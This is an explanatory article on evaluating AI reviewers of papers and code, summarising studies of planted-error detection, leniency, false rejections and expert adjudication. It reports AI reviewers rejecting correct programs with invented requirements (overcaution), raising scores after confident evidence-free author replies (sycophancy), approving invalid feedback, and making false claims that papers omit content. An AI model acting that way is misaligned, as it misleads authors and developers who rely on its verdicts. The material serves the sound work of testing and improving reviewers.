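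The results of Dycke and Gurevych are much worse. They took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and made 391 copies with faulty logic and 540 with harmless edits. Some of the faulty copies described a correlation as a cause. In others, the conclusion included a result that the experiments had not produced, or a result was weakened so that it no longer supported the conclusion. Three researchers checked a sample of the faulty copies and found that the edits had made about 90% of them unsound. The reviewing systems included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and two models that other groups had trained on peer reviews.

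Dycke and Gurevych measured whether faulty logic changed the reviews more than harmless edits did, rather than looking for a comment on each error. They compared the number of remarks about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the score, and found no significant difference for any system on any of the three measures. To show that their method could detect a reaction, they wrote artificial reviews that mentioned the flaw and gave a lower score, and these did differ significantly.

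This is strong evidence that the errors did not affect the overall assessment, but weaker evidence that the systems never noticed them. A review that replaced a minor remark about soundness with one about the planted flaw would look the same on these measures, and the reviews varied so much anyway that an occasional correct objection could go undetected. Scores also barely changed in *PaperAnchor*, which used much newer models.

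In *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues asked the models only to find errors in 713 papers, each with one error that invalidates a central claim. The models could list up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. GPT 5 did best, and its list included the error in 39.1% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 9%.

### Why the results differ

Detection rates in these studies range from almost nothing to over 80%, and no single cause explains the range. Part of the variation comes from differences between the models. Dycke and Gurevych used models from 2024 and early 2025, Xi and colleagues used GPT 5 and its contemporaries, and the highest rates come from GPT-5.5. But newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate with the short prompt was only 11% to 12%. A tester can't assume that a recent model detects most errors, and has to repeat the test whenever the model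 changes.

Detection also depends on the kind of flaw. A reviewer can find a number that contradicts a table by comparing two places in the text. Spotting an unsupported causal claim requires understanding the study, and a missing disclosure leaves nothing to compare. The errors in *FLAWS* are also hard to find because Xi and colleagues had the model that wrote each error look for it, and discarded every error it found. Only 7% of the errors GPT 5 wrote survived this and the earlier filters. The 39.1% is therefore the rate for errors selected to be difficult, not for errors in general.

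Results also depend on what the tester asks for. A referee report covers novelty, clarity and significance, so a model may leave out an error it detected in favor of points it rated as more important. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 did poorly when asked to review 13 flawed papers but better when asked to find the errors. The 471-word prompt in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* had a similar effect on newer models. Still, GPT-5.5 found more than 60% of the planted errors when asked only for a referee report.

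*Auditing AI peer reviewers* varied the model, the flaw and the request on the same papers, and found that the effect of each depended on the others. In machine learning, for example, the long prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate by 40 points and GPT-5.5's by only 17. But the study did not include the models that Dycke and Gurevych tested, so it can't show how much of their result is due to the models. A team testing its own reviewer should plant the errors it most fears and use the same prompt it will use in practice, because a model's detection rate when it is told to hunt for errors is a poor guide to how well it detects them when writing general reviews.

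### Models that approve wrong feedback

In code review, the clearest evidence of a bias toward approval comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore. It used 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback to help the students fix their programs, and the same fourteen then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Invalid feedback included wrong suggestions and remarks about code that the student had never written. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Earlier researchers had already covered one of the six, and labeling the other five took about 200 hours.

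Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy can be high despite this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pieces of feedback, 925 of them valid, and it accepts 96% of the valid pieces and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. It would accept 888 valid pieces and reject 19 invalid ones, so it would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a program that always answered "valid". A test of false endorsement therefore needs enough flawed items to report separately how often the reviewer approves them.

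Combining the judges helped only a little. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of the fourteen, they rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. More than two thirds of the invalid feedback was still accepted, and the team needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

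Their more accurate method corrects the total instead of the individual judgments. If a share *g* of the feedback is valid, and the judge accepts a share *a* of valid feedback and rejects a share *r* of invalid feedback, then the share it accepts overall is

*P* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*).

Once human labels have provided *a* and *r*, the tester can solve for *g*. The judge in the example accepts 94.4% of everything, and applying the formula to this rate gives the true value of *g*, 92.5%. With a judge this lenient, however, an error of one point in *P* shifts *g* by almost five points. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all fourteen judges at once. With human labels for five models' feedback, they estimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto.

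This is useful for deciding which feedback model to buy, but it doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are wrong, so it can't protect the students who receive them. It also assumes that a judge is equally lenient toward every model's feedback, which might not hold for a new model.

Language models are not always biased toward approval. With Jin and Chen's yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected correct code far more often than it accepted buggy code. The models in the Singapore study are also mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their rates are a reason to test a current reviewer for leniency, but they don't predict how lenient it will be.

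### When the author pushes back

A reviewer that correctly objects to a flaw can still approve it if the author argues. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. After confident replies without evidence, the reviewers raised the scores of 81% of the papers and lowered none, with an average gain of 0.53 points. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of the conference's actual reviews from 2024 and 2025, in which 17% to 23% of scores rose after the authors replied, 75% to 81% stayed the same and about 1% fell. The comparison is approximate because the first result is a share of papers and the second is a share of individual scores. The larger effect in the experiment is more worrying because its replies contained no evidence, while real authors could offer some.

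The experiment does not show that the AI reviewers' original objections were right. Some may have been mistaken, in which case a higher score may have been fairer even though the argument for it was bad.

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer withdraws objections because of the author's argument or only because of the author's confidence. The tester answers each objection that correctly identified a planted error with a confident reply that contains no evidence, such as "This is standard practice in our field and the result is correct." The tester also answers the false alarms from the clean copies, but with evidence that they are wrong. A good reviewer keeps the correct objections and withdraws the false alarms. If it withdraws both at about the same rate, it is responding to confidence and not to the argument. The tester should record the comment and the verdict separately, since a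 reviewer might repeat its objection and still raise the score.

### What a clean report is worth

When a reviewer reports nothing, the work may still have a serious error. How likely this is depends on the reviewer's detection rate and on how common such errors are. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers have one serious error each, and that the reviewer never flags a sound paper.

If 200 of 1,000 papers have a serious error, the risk before review is 20%. A reviewer that detects 70% of the errors flags 140 of the flawed papers and misses 60. If it also gives clean reports to all 800 sound papers, 60 of the 860 papers with clean reports, or about 7%, have a serious error. A reviewer that detects only 12% of the errors misses 176 flawed papers. A clean report from that reviewer lowers the risk only slightly, to about 18% (176 of 976).

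These two rates are close to those of Skepthical and of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the short prompt on the astrophysics papers. Both systems can return a polished report, so a reader who has not seen the test results cannot tell that when one of them reports no errors, this is much stronger evidence that the paper is sound than when the other does. At a detection rate of 39.1%, which GPT 5 reached on the difficult errors in *FLAWS*, the remaining risk would be about 13%.

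False alarms make clean reports rarer and slightly less reassuring. If the 70% reviewer wrongly flags a quarter of the sound papers, only 600 of them get a clean report, and the risk that a paper with a clean report is flawed rises from 7% to 9%.

Completely clean reports on research papers are uncommon. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Usually a report just lacks comments on one kind of problem. It might have several on the statistics, for instance, and none on the citations. The same calculation then applies, using the detection rate for that kind of error. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt detected 18.2% of misrepresented sources in astrophysics papers. If a fifth of such papers contained this error, a report with no comments on citations would lower the risk only from 20% to about 17%.

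Explicit approval needs a separate calculation, because a reviewer may be more or less willing to approve work than to say nothing about it. In the Singapore example, the judge accepted 888 valid and 56 invalid pieces of feedback. About 6% of the feedback it approved was invalid, compared with 7.5% of all the feedback it was given.

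## Testing whether the reviewer rejects correct work

Planted errors show how often a reviewer misses a flaw, but not how often it rejects sound work. To measure that, the tester needs work that deserves to pass. Copies of papers without planted errors can give a rough count of false alarms, but even an accepted paper may contain mistakes, so the tester needs firmer evidence that the work was right before counting a rejection as a contradiction.

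### Finding work known to be right

Code is the easiest kind of work to start with, because a tester can run it. A test suite lists inputs and the outputs a program should return for them. A program that passes is correct on those inputs but may fail on others.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) checked the programs that Jin and Chen had used, which come from three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python tasks, and QuixBugs contains algorithms with known defects. Each MBPP test defined a checking function but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The HumanEval tests did run, but 17 of the 164 programs labeled correct failed a larger public test suite for the same tasks.

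Farrag then assembled a cleaner set of 424 programs, including Java translations, labeling them correct if they passed the strongest public tests for each task. Later checks against the written requirements still found defects in 79 of them. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, although 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Because the program had passed its tests, a reviewer that correctly rejected it for this defect would have lost a point.

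Tests can also fail correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested reviewers on hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and labeled each design correct or buggy by simulation. Six of the 120 "buggy" designs had no logic error and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing and starting values. They accounted for 59 of the 118 cases in which a reviewer seemed to miss a bug, and Mahmud removed them from the main results.

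A tester can catch many such problems with little effort. Running the tests on a program known to be broken shows whether they can fail at all. When a reviewer rejects a supposedly correct program and says it fails on a particular input, the tester can run the program on that input and compare the result with the requirement.

A proof checked by computer is stronger evidence of correctness than any test suite. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language and the software checks every step, so the result holds for all inputs. But the software can't check whether the formal statement is the one the author intended. Suppose someone proves that a sorting function always returns a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that the list contain the original items. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy that statement. The prose version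 of a proof can also have a gap that the formal version doesn't, so a reviewer that reads the prose may be right to object to it.

Many decisions, such as whether to accept a paper or include a study in a medical review, have no test or proof to check them against. For these, the tester can use cases where two people independently reached the same decision. Both people may still have made the same mistake, and their agreement is much weaker evidence if the second person knew the first one's answer.

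The set also has to be large enough. If a reviewer wrongly rejects none of 100 correct items, the tester can conclude only that its rate of wrong rejections is probably below about 3%.

### Jin and Chen's paired programs

Jin and Chen put together 737 pairs of programs, 164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs. The programs in each pair have the same written requirement, but one is labeled correct and the other buggy.

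The table compares the short yes-or-no prompt with the long one, which also asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

| Model | Correct HumanEval programs rejected: short → long | Correct MBPP programs rejected | Correct QuixBugs programs rejected | Buggy HumanEval programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 35.9% → 87.9% | 35.0% → 60.0% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 34.7% → 39.6% | 25.0% → 32.5% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
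| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 40.0% → 50.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 74.7% → 88.2% | 52.5% → 77.5% | 17.1% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 40.0% → 62.5% | 6.7% → 4.9% |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted four fewer buggy programs with the long prompt than with the short one, but rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43. Every model rejected more correct programs with the long prompt in all three collections. Gemini changed least, although the share of buggy QuixBugs programs it accepted fell from 22.5% with the short prompt to 17.5% with the long one. Llama rejected most of the correct programs regardless of the prompt.

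The prompt that added only an explanation had less consistent effects and didn't always make the reviewer stricter. It more than doubled GPT-4o's rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval, to 58.5%. With the same prompt, Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs (31.1%) and accepted more than twice as many buggy ones (14.6%).

#### The reasons for wrong rejections

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by their main reason. The most common was a supposed logic error (48.2%), often given without an input that would show it. Next came a requirement that the task did not contain (14.1%), a supposed error at a boundary, such as using "less than" in place of "less than or equal to" (13.2%), and a misreading of the specification (11.7%). Complaints about style, speed or numerical precision were rare. Most explanations amounted to a claim that the program gave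 wrong answers, which a developer can check by asking for an input that triggers the error.

Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the two, and it found 61 contradictions in its own reviews. In 93% of them, GPT-4o had rejected the program while explaining why it was correct. Gemini's reviews had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it accepted the program and then described something wrong with it.

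The exact percentages are less certain than they appear in the table. An earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), reported that GPT-4o with the short prompt rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 26.2% in the table. The long prompt raised wrong rejections in both studies, so the evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

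The 2025 study also tried a prompt that had the model summarize the requirement and what the code does, then compare the two. GPT-4o's rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval fell to 14.6%. However, the study included no buggy programs, so it couldn't measure whether the new prompt also let more bugs through.

### Newer models and corrected labels

All five models in the 2026 study date from 2024 or 2025. In November 2026, Farrag gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. The table shows the average share of correct programs that the models rejected. The averages in the last two rows also include Java programs.

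| Models and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, disputed programs also checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models rejected about a third as many programs as the older ones under identical scoring. Sampling settings and system prompts also differed between the two studies, so better models may not explain the whole drop. Correcting the labels then reduced the false rejection rates by more than two thirds, because many of the rejected programs had been wrongly labeled as correct.

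This also casts doubt on the list of reasons. Jin and Chen assumed that the programs were correct, so they treated every claimed logic or boundary error as imaginary. Farrag examined the supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected with the long prompt and found that 39 more were defective. In 29 of them, a model had correctly identified the defect. Some of the 4,190 explanations were probably accurate too, although nobody has rechecked them.

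The lowest rates in the table may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Faulty programs that every model accepted mostly stayed in the set as "correct", and each one lowered the models' rates. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a defect. For 29 programs, the only problem was at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for Java to store. If those programs count as correct, the rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%.

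The six models' rejection rates also differed widely. On the labels checked with stronger tests, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the correct programs with the short prompt, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Most of the six are small, cheap models. With the long prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

#### What the longer prompt adds

The long prompt hardly changed how many buggy programs the newer models caught, but it made their rejections more useful. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its proposed fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time. A fix for a correct program can at best leave it as good as it was. After Farrag excluded the programs later found to be defective, 35 of 121 such fixes (28.9%) failed the tests or did not run. A developer who accepts one without testing it can therefore introduce a bug. Jin and Chen's remedy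 was a filter that runs the fix and the original program and compares them.

Letting the reviewer run code did not stop it from rejecting correct work. Farrag gave the Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 HumanEval programs and permission to run Python. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct (18.2%). It used commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. That can show that the fix works, but not that the original was broken. A tester should therefore check the agent's log to see which program it ran.

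#### Hardware designs and the order of the answer

Mahmud found the same imbalance in hardware. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of designs, one correct and one buggy. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct designs. In total, the twelve models missed 59 bugs and made 325 wrong rejections, in which they misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or resets, and objected to legal features of newer versions of the language. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of the correct designs, far fewer than in Farrag's test, so a rejection rate measured on one kind of code may not apply to another.

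The hardware study also suggests why Jin and Chen's longer prompts did so badly. Those prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not change the verdict. Mahmud varied the order with three models that tended to answer briefly. Putting the explanation first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Telling the models to trace the design step by step after giving the verdict did not help. Combining step-by-step tracing with the explanation-first order raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing wrong rejections. In Jin and Chen's earlier study, the prompt for comparing the code with the requirement also put the analysis before the verdict, and it reduced GPT-4o's wrong rejections. A team that wants explanations can probably avoid much of the extra strictness by asking for them first.

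### How often a rejection is right

A developer who receives a rejection wants to know how likely it is that the program is actually broken. That depends on how common bugs are, as well as on the reviewer. If a share *b* of the programs are buggy, and the reviewer rejects a share *d* of the buggy programs and a share *f* of the correct ones, then the share of its rejections that are right is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

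Suppose a team submits 1,000 programs, 100 of them buggy. The table applies GPT-4o's rates on HumanEval and the lowest rates for Farrag's six models.

| Reviewer and prompt | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | All rejections | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 98 | 236 | 334 | 29% |
| GPT-4o, explanation and fix | 100 | 659 | 759 | 13% |
| Newer models, verdict only | 99 | 33 | 132 | 75% |
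| Newer models, explanation and fix | 99 | 53 | 152 | 65% |

With GPT-4o, the long prompt catches about two more buggy programs and wrongly rejects 423 more correct ones. A developer who investigated every rejection would find nothing wrong with almost seven out of eight of the rejected programs. The newer models are much better, and a team may well accept 20 more wrong rejections in return for fixes that usually work.

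When bugs are rare, even a low rate of wrong rejections can make most rejections wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 programs were buggy, the newer models with the long prompt would still reject about 58 correct ones, and only about one rejection in seven would be right. Half of the programs in a paired test are buggy, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable a rejection will be in a project where most changes are correct. The tester should measure *d* and *f* separately and then combine them with the team's own estimate of *b*.

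### Disagreement with human decisions

No test suite can settle whether a conference should accept a paper. The NeurIPS experiments show why how often an AI reviewer disagrees with human reviewers can't serve as its error rate either.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which two committees at a machine learning conference reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment at the same conference in 2021, with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23.0%). They would have disagreed on about 35% if they had picked papers at random at the same acceptance rate.

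In either year, an AI reviewer could have rejected half of the papers one committee had accepted and disagreed with that committee no more than the other committee did. A tester therefore needs a second human opinion on the same items to find out how much disagreement to expect between competent people, though disagreement at that level doesn't make the AI's rejections right.

Much of the disagreement was a matter of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how harshly each reviewer generally scored, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. In 48% of the responses to a survey after the 2021 experiment, senior committee members described the paper as borderline and saw no real disagreement between the committees.

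In some other disagreements, one committee had missed an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had found. The organizers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered the papers fatally flawed. An AI that objected to one of those papers would have been right despite contradicting the committee that accepted it.

A tester gets a better set of papers by using only those that both committees accepted. According to the published results, there were 99 such papers in 2021. But two committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have both accepted about 46, so a double acceptance is only moderate evidence of quality. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against equating agreement with correctness. Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

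### Adjudicating disagreements

Someone has to examine each disagreement to find out who was right, and the original decision makers are a poor choice. In the 2021 survey, only 7% of responses said the other committee had made the right decision, while 45% stood by their own.

Some of the best evidence comes from systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question. Researchers first screen papers to decide which to include, often with two people working independently. An AI can serve as another screener, but its results are hard to interpret if nobody settles its disagreements with the humans. In *Validation of large language models (Llama 3 and ChatGPT-4o mini)* (2025), Llama 3 selected 140 papers and the humans selected 84, with 62 in common. The study left the disagreements, 78 papers chosen only by Llama and 22 chosen only by the humans, for later research. If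 the 62 shared choices were right, between 44% and 100% of Llama's selections were relevant.

#### A blind procedure

The humans and the AI should first judge the same items without seeing each other's answers. Someone other than the adjudicator then collects the disagreements and reduces each position to one claim with its supporting passages. That person also removes names, confidence ratings and, as far as possible, any writing style that would reveal which position is the AI's, and puts the two positions in random order.

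The adjudicator examines the work and records a judgment before reading either position, then decides between them. The adjudicator must be able to answer "both defensible" or "the criterion is unclear", or matters of choice will be recorded as errors. The adjudicator also needs to know the field well enough to recognize its accepted practices. A second adjudicator should judge some of the same cases to show how stable the rulings are.

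The adjudicator should also receive some items on which the humans and the AI agreed, mixed in without a label. Otherwise, mistakes they share will go undetected.

#### Studies that settled who was right

In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two humans screen 251 papers on three orthopedic topics. A senior author ruled on every disagreement. In seven cases, GPT-5 disagreed with a decision both humans shared, and the senior author sided with GPT-5 in four. In five of the seven, GPT-5 excluded a paper that both humans wanted to include, and three of those exclusions were right. One of the three papers included 19-year-olds, although the review was limited to patients under 18. A tester who treated the humans' shared decision as correct would have counted all seven cases as AI errors.

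The study also has two weaknesses. Its methods section does not mention blinding the senior author to which decisions came from GPT-5, and nobody rechecked the 237 papers on which the two humans and GPT-5 all agreed. If all three were wrong about 2% of these, that would add about five errors to the three that the study found for GPT-5. The reported accuracy of 97% to 100% is therefore probably a little too high.

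*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini on a harder task, judging how likely 128 studies of industrial chemicals called PFAS were to be biased. The model rated each study in eight respects, such as how the researchers chose participants, using passages that human reviewers had selected. Its rating matched the human consensus in 64.5% of cases and was stricter in 32.6%, usually "probably low" risk where the humans had put "low". The two humans gave the same rating 81.2% of the time.

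In 85 cases, GPT-5-mini and the humans rated the risk at opposite ends of the scale. An expert reassessed these cases and sided with the humans in 47%, sided with GPT-5-mini in 31%, and chose a rating in between in 22%. So fewer than half of the apparent AI errors were clearly errors. The expert worked from descriptions of both sides' justifications, so a persuasive explanation could have influenced the rulings.

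High agreement would not have proved much here either, because the human consensus was "low" for 924 of the 1,007 ratings. A program that always answered "low" would have matched it about 92% of the time.

#### When the criterion is at fault

Some disagreements come from how the question is worded. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues had five models apply a 21-item checklist to 38 studies that human experts had already rated. On one yes-or-no item, the models agreed with the experts only about 10% of the time. Guessing would normally produce far more agreement, so the models probably read the question differently from the experts. Agreement improved after the researchers replaced vague terms, split questions that asked two things at once, and removed items that depended on earlier answers. However,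 the experts had used the old wording, and better agreement with their ratings does not show that the ratings were right.

Human labels can have the same problem. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* (2026) used two trained people to label each article independently and an expert to settle their disagreements. An audit of the data-sharing labels still corrected about a third of them, mostly because people had understood the definition differently rather than overlooked something. If the adjudicator finds that a criterion has two reasonable readings, the tester should rewrite it and have both the humans and the AI judge the items again. Counting the original disagreement against the AI would penalize it for ambiguous instructions.

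## Checking whether the reviewer's statements are true

Even if an adjudicator rules that a paper deserved rejection, the reviewer's reasons for rejecting it may be false, so the tester has to check the reviewer's individual statements.

### Splitting a review into claims

Most comments contain more than one claim. Suppose a reviewer calls a study of translation software unconvincing because the authors tested only European languages and left out the strongest competing system. The tester can check both claims by reading the paper. But the comment also assumes that the authors meant their software to work for other languages, and that the competing system existed when they submitted the paper. If one of these assumptions is false, the part of the objection that depends on it fails, even if both stated claims are true.

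For each claim, the tester looks for evidence that would settle it, such as a passage in the work, a few lines of code, a test run or a cited source. In *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), annotators recorded whether they had relied on the submitted paper, a paper it referred to or their own knowledge. Judgments based on personal knowledge most need a second opinion, because nobody else can look up the evidence.

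The tester should rate correctness before anything else. Kim and colleagues asked scientists whether a criticism was correct, then whether a correct criticism was significant, and only then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. In this order, a false claim about a paper's main result gets no credit for sounding important or including three quotations.

Four kinds of faulty remark need different checks:

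| Kind of remark | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A reviewer that received only the text of a paper criticizes the colors in a figure | Ask for the source and open it |
| Misreading | A reviewer calls a method mathematically impossible, overlooking the correction that makes it work | Compare the claim with the whole passage |
| False claim that something is missing | A reviewer complains that a study ignores a known bias, which the study corrects in its methods section | Search the whole work, including supplements and code |
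| True remark with the wrong weight | A reviewer treats unpublished settings as a serious gap in a field where nobody publishes them | Ask someone who knows the field |

Invented facts, misreadings and false claims of absence are all fabrications, but they are worth counting separately because a reviewer that overlooks passages in long documents needs a different fix from one that makes up references. A true remark that the reviewer gives too much or too little weight is not a fabrication, and counting it as one makes the reviewer look less truthful than it is.

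### What 45 scientists found

Kim and colleagues applied this order of rating to all 2,960 criticisms in their study. Of the 82 papers, 38 were in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. Each paper's human reviews and pre-review manuscript were public, so people and AI agents had reviewed the same version. The scientists rated papers in their own subfields and picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

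| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

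All three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 points less often than the top-rated human, and none was significantly more accurate than the lowest-rated human. GPT-5.2 still led on the combined measure, because the scientists rated more of its correct criticisms as significant. Its lead over the top-rated human was statistically significant, while Claude and Gemini were not distinguishable from that human.

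The format of the reviews probably helped the AI reviewers on the combined measure. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, with the most significant first, while the human reviewers wrote as many as they liked, 8.8 on average. A human who adds a list of typos lowers the share of their criticisms that count as significant, and a reviewer limited to its five best points has no room for typos. Listing typos may also have raised the human scores for correctness, since typos are easy to identify correctly. Kim and colleagues, however, consider the five-criticism limit a stricter standard for the AI.

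The correctness scores can't be converted into fabrication rates either. The scientists had to choose "not correct" if they had any doubt about a criticism's main point, or if the reviewer had not stated it clearly. The 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms marked "not correct" therefore include some that were only vague.

#### How far the scientists agreed

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, from 27 of the papers. The two scientists agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases and on evidence in 88.0%, but on significance, which had three levels, in only 59.9%.

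The scientists' agreement on correctness is less reassuring than it looks, because they agreed mostly on criticisms that both judged correct. Both accepted 743 criticisms as correct, both rejected 36, and they split on the other 129. So both rejected only 22% of the 165 criticisms that at least one of them rejected. Kappa was 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less affected by such lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82, but the scientists still disagreed about most of the criticisms that either of them rejected. One expert's "not correct" is therefore weak evidence about a single comment, and a tester who wants to publish a list of a reviewer's fabrications should have a second expert confirm each one.

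#### Criticisms that nobody else raised

An AI criticism can be correct even if no human reviewer raised it. In the study, about 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the paper, and the scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of those that a human had also raised. Using the human reviews as an answer key would take much less work than having scientists rate each criticism, but it would wrongly count about four in five of the unmatched criticisms as false alarms.

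Agreement between AI reviewers is not a good substitute for checking their statements. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, 20.9% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3.4% of the pairs from two humans. AI reviewers may well make the same mistakes too. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an extreme case in which ten AI reviewers unanimously endorsed a claim of a security flaw in the OpenSSL library, which a single test then refuted.

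### Common weaknesses

The scientists could also comment freely on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 categories. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI ignored the norms of the field. Another 46 were about demands that were excessive or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about false claims that something was missing from the paper. The next most common complaints were repetition among the three AI reviewers (28) and vague or wordy reviews (24). Commenting was optional, so these counts reflect what the scientists noticed, not how often each fault occurred.

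One of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a particle physics paper ignored a norm of the field. The criticism was that the fixed values and software needed to reproduce the analysis had not been published. The expert agreed that these were absent from the paper, but explained that research groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep them internally and are not expected to share them. The same request might have been reasonable in another field. A tester without a physicist would probably have rated the criticism as correct and significant.

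The false claims of absence are more serious, because the reviewer faults a paper for omitting something it contains. One of the papers projected future air pollution in China from the output of climate models. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that such models are known to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions, and that the paper had not corrected for this. The reviewer was right about the models, but the manuscript included an equation and several lines explaining how the modeled values were adjusted to match measurements from 2012 to 2017.

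Kim and colleagues blame such errors on the length of the material. When an agent's working history grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, and details can disappear. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The main manuscripts averaged under 9,000 words, which fits easily within the limits of all three models, so any overflow would have to come from supplements, code and search results. The agent may instead have failed to connect the correction with the bias. A tester could check by giving the agent only the manuscript and seeing whether the false claim disappears.

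Nine comments complained that the AI had cited evidence newer than the manuscript. A criticism based on such evidence can be true but unfair to the author, like the claim that Java 25 was the latest version, so the tester needs a reference date here too.

### PeerReview Bench

Few teams can repeat 469 hours of expert rating for every new model. Kim and colleagues therefore turned 78 of the papers into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench, in which an AI judge replaces the experts. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that the judge rates as correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of human criticisms rated by the experts as meeting all three standards that the reviewer also raised. The table shows eight of the twelve models, each limited to five criticisms per paper.

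| Model | Precision | Recall | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 29.7% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
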